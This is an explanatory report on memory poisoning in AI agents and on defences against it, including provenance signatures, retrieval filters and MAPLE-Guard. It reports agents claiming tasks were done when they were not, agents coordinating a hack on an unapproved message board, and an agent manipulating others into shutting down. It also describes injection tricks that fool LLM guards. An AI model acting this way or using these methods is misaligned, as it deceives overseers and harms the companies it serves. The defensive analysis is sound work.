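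Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison the memory of real users' assistants. The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a request already written, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products and others in health and finance.

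These figures count attempts, and the success of those attempts varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft did not measure how many memories changed or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result. To illustrate the possible harm, it describes a fictional finance director who signs a large contract on an assistant's advice, weeks after clicking a button that planted the recommendation in the assistant's memory.

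Authentication cannot catch these requests because they come from the user's own logged-in session. An assistant could limit what a click can do by asking the user to confirm each new memory that comes from a link. But once the preference is in memory, neither control prevents the biased advice, because recommending the wrong supplier is still within the assistant's permissions.

In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help him write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The text was on a web page he could edit, and Ash kept the link in its memory, so he could change the instructions later. He added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in certain ways, and on one of them Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without anyone telling it to.

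Knowing the researcher's identity would not have been enough, because he was not pretending to be the owner. Ash also needed a rule that only its owner could set standing instructions. The program would have had to apply that rule to every edit of the page, since the text was harmless when Ash first saved the link.

### The case for putting identity first

Unit 42 argues that secure communication between agents requires trust that each side can verify, because every other control depends on reliable identification. A token limit applies to a particular holder, a filter depends on who is asking, and a trust label records where the data came from. If an attacker can supply a false identity, these controls may work correctly but for the wrong party. This happened at ServiceNow, where the platform gave an outsider the rights meant for an administrator.

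Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude from the case of the false owner that an agent that accepts whatever identity a person presents is open to attack whenever the conversation moves to a new channel where the agent doesn't know about earlier suspicions. They also note that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity one of its priorities in February 2026, alongside authorization and security.

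Identity could also make answers more reliable, because a company whose agent signs its replies can be held responsible for a false one and so has a reason to keep its records accurate. This argument is plausible between companies with a contract but weaker inside one company, and signing offers no protection against an error the company has not noticed.

### The case that identity settles only who spoke

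Sceptics can accept all of this and still point out that confirming who sent a message doesn't verify its content. The false account number, the false accusation in the recipients' inboxes and the research assistant's questions each came from the right agent.

It can be hard even to establish who sent a message. In another test in the trial, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. The agents didn't believe the email and messaged the Discord account for confirmation. A reply from the account said it still belonged to the owner, and both agents treated this as proof. They were right, but an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same account.

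Checks on approved connections also miss unapproved ones. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged messages and files on an unapproved message board and coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

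The two positions conflict mainly over what a company should do next. If its agents share API keys or accept a display name as proof of identity, the company should fix identity first, because limits and filters that rely on a false name protect very little. The company in the purchasing example already has certificates, signed messages and narrow tokens. It should next compare account numbers before paying, because a stronger certificate would not make the account number more likely to be correct.

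The documented cases fit this division. Authentication would have stopped the ServiceNow impersonation and the orders from the false owner. Narrower authority would have stopped or limited the agents that enlisted others, the unwanted share purchase and the leak from the travel assistant. Neither would have corrected a biased recommendation or a false account number already in memory. Researchers chose most of these cases to demonstrate particular weaknesses, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

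### What authentication adds after a failure

Authentication still helps a company after something has gone wrong. If the supplier-records agent signed its reply and the company kept the signed reply, an investigator can prove which agent supplied the false number and when. Unit 42 lists records that nobody can alter unnoticed among the benefits of verified identity.

The investigator should not rely on the agents' own accounts. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent said it had deleted a secret, but the data was still recoverable. Signed messages and logs outside the agent's control are better evidence. The investigator can use them to trace the attack to the supplier-records agent, but can trace it back to the attacker's invoice only if the memory entry also recorded its source.

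The company can then revoke that agent's credential, and the other agents will stop accepting its answers once the revocation reaches them. The payment agent can keep working with account numbers from the accounting database. A shared credential is harder to revoke without affecting everyone who uses it. ServiceNow's connections used the same secret for every customer, so replacing it affected them all. Revocation does not recover the 4,000 euros or remove any copy of the number that the purchasing agent has saved.

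Separate identities can also limit how far a failure spreads, if each identity has its own permissions. The supplier-records agent could not order transfers, so the attacker had to wait for a genuine invoice and could take no more than its amount. Unit 42's travel assistant kept a separate memory for each user, so the poisoned summary affected only one person. ServiceNow's agents, by contrast, ran with all the rights of the administrator who started the session. If the agent that edited records had also been limited by its own permissions, they could have blocked it from opening the confidential ticket, even though the administrator was allowed to read it.

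## Which defences limit the spread, and at what cost?

If the supplier-records agent had saved the false account number with its source, the payment program could have rejected the number, and an investigator could have traced it to the attacker's invoice. Several defences against poisoned memory rely on recording sources. Others screen entries before an agent saves them, compare them when it retrieves them, or stop them from moving into shared memory. When these defences fail, the company has to remove the poisoned entries and everything derived from them.

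### Recording where an entry came from

The provenance of a memory entry is a record of who wrote it, which source it came from and which earlier entries it draws on. Suppose the company's agents share a memory with these entries:

| Entry | Content | Writer | Source | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The packaging supplier's account ends in 7731. | Supplier-records agent | PDF invoice from an outside email | None |
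| B | Paid the supplier 4,000 euros at the account ending in 7731. | Purchasing agent | Its own work | A |
| C | The supplier's usual account ends in 7731. | Supplier-records agent | Summary of earlier entries | A, B |

A program can use the last two columns to determine that all three entries depend on one outside invoice. Without those columns, the entries seem to confirm one another.

An attacker who could edit this record could make the invoice look like the accounting database. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) guards against this by giving each writer a private key to sign its entries. The signature covers the content, the writer, the time and the links to earlier entries. The system also adds a hash of each signed entry to a log that makes later changes detectable.

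A valid signature shows that a registered writer produced this exact entry and that nobody has altered it since. If the supplier-records agent signs entry A, the signature will be valid even though the entry is false.

Ouyang and Hou demonstrated this limit with three scripted attacks. Signatures stopped an unregistered writer from adding entries, but they did not stop poison that the agent saved under its own name or that reached memory through its own summary. The full system stopped all three attacks, but the test used fixed inputs and no live language model, so it mainly confirms that the rules work as designed.

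### Keeping the label through a summary

When the supplier-records agent summarises entries A and B as entry C, it writes a new sentence and signs it. Unless the program copies A's label to C, the account number will look like the agent's own finding. Ouyang and Hou argue that FIDES, which labels data while an agent plans, has this gap because it drops the labels when the agent writes to memory.

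Their system gives each entry a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside). For each earlier entry *p* in the agent's context, it estimates a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much *p* influenced the new entry *c*. The new entry takes the highest risk level among the earlier entries whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*:

level(*c*) = max{level(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*}

The simplest method gives every entry in the context a weight of 1. This keeps the label on anything the outside text could have influenced, but also labels many entries it did not influence. A second language model can estimate the weights more selectively, though this adds a model call to each write.

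Those estimates can lose the label over a long chain of summaries. If the weight of the first link is 0.9 and each later weight is 0.7 times the one before, the fifth is

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

A threshold of 0.3 would keep the label for four summaries and lose it at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of this length. If no weight exceeds the threshold, their system treats the new entry as trusted by default. An attacker who tricks the second model into giving low weights could therefore remove the label. Developers can reverse this default, but the system will then block more legitimate actions.

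A company can also lose labels when it moves an agent's memory to another system. *MutMem* (2026) describes a format called Portable Agent Memory that keeps the links between entries during such a move.

### Using the label before a payment

A label helps only if a program checks it before the agent acts. In Ouyang and Hou's system, developers can specify which sources may supply each detail of an action. For example, the recipient of a payment could come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside document. The agent can still read and discuss the document, but if it tries to pay an account named there, the program can refuse, ask the user, or substitute the account from the trusted bill.

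This was tested with GPT-5.3-Codex on six cases, each pairing a banking task with an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in one case and the agent completed the user's task in two. Refusing untrusted payment details stopped every attack and let the agent complete four tasks. Substituting trusted details raised the number of completed tasks to five. The test used the benchmark's correct answers in place of trusted bills, so a company would need its own reliable source of payment details to get the same benefit.

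They also tested poison that persists between sessions. The model summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Without a defence, it took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials (25 percent). With the labels it never did, although a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent.

### Screening entries before the agent saves them

A filter can keep some poison out of memory, but Dash and colleagues found that filters built for prompt injection often miss ordinary-looking falsehoods.

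False alarms also create work for staff, even with PromptArmor, the best of those filters, which wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts. If one text in 10,000 is hostile, PromptArmor would flag about 100 harmless texts for every hostile one it receives, and would catch the hostile one about two times in three. Staff would have to review nearly 150 harmless texts for each attack caught.

People can also check an agent's proposed memories before freezing them, as in Lin and colleagues' VerificAgent. This suits a small set of lasting rules better than supplier notes that change every day.

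Telling the model to reject suspicious memories takes few resources, but an attacker who knows about the defence can adapt to it. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to strengthen the assistant's instructions against attacks that plant false memories. With these instructions, Kimi-K2.6 saved 6.2 percent of the false memories about conversation from the original attack, but 64.6 percent of those from an attack adapted to the defence. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate rose from 0.4 to 21.8 percent.

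The same researchers trained small detectors on models' activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. With only 125 training documents, the detectors ranked a hostile document above a harmless one more than 95 percent of the time. This is promising for companies that run their own models, but customers who use a model through a web service usually cannot see its activations.

### Comparing retrieved memories

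A false memory entry may look harmless alone and stand out only beside other entries. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares entries when an agent retrieves them. Suppose the supplier-records agent retrieves five entries about the packaging supplier. The system has the model reason about the current request from each entry separately. It then extracts the main steps of each line of reasoning, scores how far each line departs from the others, and discards entries whose score exceeds a threshold. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", which the agent consults before later actions to avoid repeating the mistake.

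Wei and colleagues report that this defence cut attack success by more than 95 percent on several benchmarks. It cut the success of indirect attacks, in which the agent saves its own corrupted answers and relies on them later, by more than 60 percent. It also had the highest accuracy on harmless tasks of the defences they tested.

A-MemGuard assumes that only a small share of the memory is malicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that breaks this assumption by flooding the memory with consistent false entries. These become the majority, so A-MemGuard no longer treats them as outliers. The same could happen without a flood if an agent keeps copying one falsehood. Entries A, B and C would outnumber a single correct entry even though all three came from the same invoice.

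The paper's own defence, SENTINEL, combines provenance labels with a check for entries that imitate an agent's past reasoning. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das also check more than the content of entries, because coordinated attacks can leave patterns in a batch's metadata. Both approaches address floods more directly than a vote does.

A-MemGuard is also slow, since the model has to reason about each retrieved memory. *MIND* (2026) compares it with a lighter filter that avoids repeated model calls. On a question-answering benchmark, an episode with MIND took 23.1 seconds on average, about as long as with no defence. MIND was 70.4 percent faster than A-MemGuard, which would have taken about 78 seconds if this means 70.4 percent less time. MIND gave only partial protection on that benchmark, lowering one measure of attack success from 72.8 to 33.9 percent.

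A separate language model can also inspect memories for suspicious content. *MemMorph* (2026) tested such an auditor against false experience records that steer an agent towards a particular tool. The auditor lowered the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, more than the other two defences tested, but the attack still succeeded on more than half the tasks.

### MAPLE-Guard's four checks

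A retrieval filter acts only after the poison is in memory, and by then other agents may have copies. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks an entry at four points: when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory ("promotion"), and when another agent reuses it.

The first three checks use a risk score *r*, a weighted sum of eight signals between 0 and 1:

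*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₈*r*₈

The entry's source and recorded history account for 44 percent of the total weight. Most of the rest comes from fixed lists of phrases, such as claims that something is "verified" or instructions to choose a particular answer. Ordinary code computes the score without calling a language model.

- **Writing:** The program rejects text that seems to contain passwords or keys. It quarantines high-risk entries, which keeps them in storage but prevents agents from using them. It adds a warning to some less risky entries without removing the suspicious text.
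- **Retrieval:** The program blocks entries that score 0.48 or more and ranks the rest by relevance, usefulness, trust and risk.
- **Promotion:** The score limit is lower, at 0.34, because more agents will be able to read the entry. The program also refuses any entry marked as coming from outside.
- **Reuse by another agent:** The program checks that the entry is active and that this agent may read it.

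The system also learns from results. After each task, it updates the usefulness of every memory the agents used:

new usefulness = 0.8 × old usefulness + 0.2 × *R*

*R* is 1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. An entry that starts at zero falls to −0.2 after one failure and about −0.49 after three. A correct entry loses the same amount if it was in use when a task failed for another reason.

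### Results with and without MAPLE-Guard

Xiong and colleagues tested groups of eight agents, three of which the attacker controlled. Each run had 200 tasks, and the agents exchanged messages for three rounds. "Damage" in the table is the share of the other five agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved poisoned memory. "Tasks solved" is the share of tasks answered correctly by at least half or by a strict majority of those five agents, depending on the test.

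| Test | Model | Damage: no defence | Damage: MAPLE-Guard | Tasks solved: no defence | Tasks solved: MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3.5-122B | 51.4% | 0.3% | 46.7% | 89.5% |
| Long user histories | Qwen3.5-122B | 38.2% | 0.9% | 54.0% | 74.3% |
| Actions in apps | Qwen3.5-122B | 34.7% | 0.2% | 42.5% | 99.8% |
| Common sense | Qwen3.5-122B | 37.7% | 23.6% | 68.3% | 79.5% |
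| Tool use | Qwen3.5-122B | 20.6% | 4.9% | 79.8% | 98.3% |
| General knowledge | Gemma 4 31B | 75.1% | 5.8% | 22.0% | 56.2% |
| Long user histories | Gemma 4 31B | 67.8% | 0.7% | 38.2% | 42.3% |
| Actions in apps | Gemma 4 31B | 68.8% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 95.3% |
| Common sense | Gemma 4 31B | 28.7% | 21.8% | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Tool use | Gemma 4 31B | 84.4% | 56.1% | 14.8% | 33.3% |

The guard reduced damage in every test, but much less in the common-sense test and in the tool-use test on Gemma. Each test used a different attack, so either the task or the attack could explain the differences between tests. In the common-sense test, the guard had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers set some of its trust values according to which agents the attacker controlled.

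Xiong and colleagues define a separate measure for each stage of an attack. The use rate is the share of poisoned entries found by a search that pass the retrieval check and enter an agent's context. The exposure rate is the share of agents outside the attacker's control, including those the attacker never targeted, that receive at least one such entry. Both rates fell in the test with apps. The persistence rate is the share of stored poison that is still active after a dormant period. An agent can have a low use rate while poison remains in its memory, so removing the guard later could revive the attack.

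Seven other defences ran in the same test system, so comparisons with them are fairer than comparisons between papers. The six that inspected the agents' messages and behaviour gave uneven protection against poisoned memory. One of them, GUARDIAN, raised damage in the app test on Qwen from 34.7 to 56.5 percent. The seventh, PIGuard, screened retrieved memories for prompt injections and beat MAPLE-Guard in the tool-use test on Gemma, with damage of 32.3 percent against 56.1. In the app test on Gemma, PIGuard cut damage to 0.3 percent, but the agents solved only 24.8 percent of tasks, hardly more than without a defence.

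Combining PIGuard and MAPLE-Guard worked better than using either alone in some cases. With both defences, Gemma solved 69.6 percent of the tasks with long user histories, compared with 55.4 percent using only PIGuard and 42.3 percent using only MAPLE-Guard.

### Do the extra checks help?

Xiong and colleagues ran MAPLE-Guard with only its retrieval check, keeping the same risk score and information. In the app test on Gemma, this version allowed 21.6 percent damage and solved 65.0 percent of tasks, while the full system allowed 0.1 percent damage and solved 88.4 percent. Damage with the retrieval check alone depended heavily on how the agents were connected. It was 52.5 percent when they formed a chain and 2.5 percent when their connections were random.

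In the test with long user histories, removing the promotion check increased damage the most, from 0.9 to 14.5 percent. This is good evidence for checking private notes before other agents can read them.

However, after each task the full system received feedback from the benchmark on whether its answer was correct, which a company would rarely have. A company that pays a false account, for example, may not learn of the mistake until the real supplier complains weeks later. Without the benchmark's feedback, damage in the app test rose from 0.1 to 16.3 percent and the share of tasks solved fell from 88.4 to 67.7 percent.

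The protection was also much weaker in larger groups, which contained more attackers. Damage fell only from 26.5 to 23.2 percent with 30 randomly connected agents, and from 24.3 to 21.8 percent with 50.

The loss of useful memory seems modest. Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard changed the share of tasks solved by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points across five tests and two models. Three of the ten results were worse with the guard. These figures don't reflect useful entries that the guard blocked if the agents solved the task anyway. In a small check of five tasks per test, agents with the guard processed 35.0 percent fewer tokens on general knowledge and 27.8 percent fewer on tool use, so it may save money on model calls.

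### A false account number under MAPLE-Guard

The attackers in these tests did not know about the guard. One who did could avoid the listed phrases, and an ordinary false account number avoids them anyway. Suppose the program correctly records that entry A came from outside. Under the published rules, its source signal is 0.85, its history signal 0.18 and its signal for distrust of the writer 0.5, so its score is

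0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25

This is below every score limit. The promotion check would still reject the entry because it came from outside, which would protect agents that read only the shared memory. But the supplier-records agent could save the number privately and retrieve it later, unless the guard's other trust and hazard values blocked it. It could then send the number to the purchasing agent in an ordinary reply, which MAPLE-Guard does not inspect.

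Attackers can also target a guard that relies on language models. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), one model keeps a separate memory of what the user wants and another judges whether each action fits. Before its models were trained for the task, the guard stopped every ordinary attack by rejecting nearly everything, and the agent completed no harmless tasks. Attackers who knew the design could tell the guard to record a harmful action as authorized, or tell the judge to approve all requests. Using both methods, they succeeded 37.5 percent of the time.

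### Confirming important facts independently

For a fact as important as an account number, the company needs separate sources, not just several agents that read the same memory.

Suppose three agents check the account number, and each source they use is wrong 10 percent of the time. This rate is invented and deliberately high. If each agent uses a separate source and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

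0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The chance that all three are right is 0.9³ = 0.729. If they all read one shared source, they are right or wrong together:

| Result | Three separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 90% |
| Some right and some wrong | 27.0% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

The agents with a shared source always agree, which could make the company more confident in them, but they are all wrong 100 times as often. If the company pays only when all three agree, separate sources reduce wrong payments to at most 0.1 percent but delay at least 27 percent of payments. If two matching answers are enough, the chance of a wrong majority is

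3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

At most 2.8 percent of payments would then go to the wrong account. The figure should be lower when errors are accidental, because two mistyped account numbers rarely match, but an attacker would plant the same number everywhere.

Even a small shared weakness can outweigh the benefit of separate sources. Suppose an attacker can corrupt all three at once in 2 percent of cases, for example because the company updated each of them from the same supplier email. The chance that all three are wrong rises to

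0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

The company therefore has to check where each source got its information. Lin and colleagues describe Louck's research on how an attacker can manufacture agreement or get a trusted tool to repeat a false claim. Louck proposes basing an entry's authority on its authenticated origin and on explicit endorsement, so that repeating a claim doesn't give it more authority.

Phoning the supplier on a known number gives independent confirmation of its account details. If the call takes ten minutes and an employee's time costs 30 euros an hour, each check costs 5 euros, which is reasonable for a 4,000-euro payment but not for every 20-euro order. The company could call once for each changed account and check later payments against the confirmed account number.

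A memory entry is weak evidence that someone made the call, because an attacker can plant the entry. Lin and colleagues describe Proof-of-Execution Memory, a system in which a trusted part of the program writes a receipt for each completed check. An agent can skip a check later only if its receipt exists.

These precautions can also exclude good information. Lin and colleagues cite work by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past a content filter. Penalising entries from untrusted sources restored some accuracy but could also remove correct evidence. For example, an honest supplier's email about a new account counts as untrusted until someone confirms it.

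### Finding everything the poison touched

When the company discovers the false number, it should first quarantine entry A, so that agents can't retrieve it but investigators still have it as evidence. It can then follow the provenance links to entries B and C, and to any report, saved procedure or agent that used them. Searching only for the account number would miss an entry such as "use the supplier's new bank details".

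Some derived entries may still be correct. If a note about payment terms draws on both the invoice and the accounting database, the supplier-records agent can rewrite it from the database alone. Lin and colleagues describe a repair method that keeps entries with independent support and repeats only the affected steps. It improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some of the faults returned later. A system called Zep Agent Skills tracks which past tasks support each saved procedure. If someone deletes one of those tasks, the system withdraws the procedures that depend on it until they are repaired.

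Rolling the memory back to an earlier copy is simpler because it does not need links between entries. But if the false number has been there for three weeks, the company loses three weeks of legitimate notes as well. Lin and colleagues add that restoring a copy must not undo the company's later decisions, such as deleting personal data or withdrawing access.

The company also has to undo what it allowed because of the false entry. It should cancel scheduled payments to the account, remove it from any approved list, and revoke tokens and approvals that name it. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations can outlast their approvals, so a payment already queued needs its own check.

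How the agents summarise their work determines how much useful memory a repair destroys. Lin and colleagues report tests of LinEra, a system that makes every recorded descendant of a deleted source unreadable. It counts everything the model could see while writing an entry as a source of that entry. The tests deleted 1 percent of the messages in ten long conversations:

| | Summaries of whole sessions | Summaries of four messages |
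|---|---|---|
| Derived memories lost | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Question-answering score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Score after deletion, before rebuilding | 13.8 | 30.7 |

A company that expects to delete or repair memories should therefore have its agents summarise small pieces of information separately. The supplier-records agent could keep one summary per invoice, so that removing a false invoice's summary would leave the agent's other notes intact.

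Showing that a repair worked is harder than showing that an attack did. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that one successful path proves an attack is possible, but a repair has to cover every place where the poison could become active again. Its review of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing derived entries, or on whether repairs last once agents resume learning. A company could test its own procedure by planting a harmless false claim in a copy of its system, letting the agents work with it for several weeks, and then removing it. If any agent still relied on the claim in later sessions, the repair would have missed a copy.
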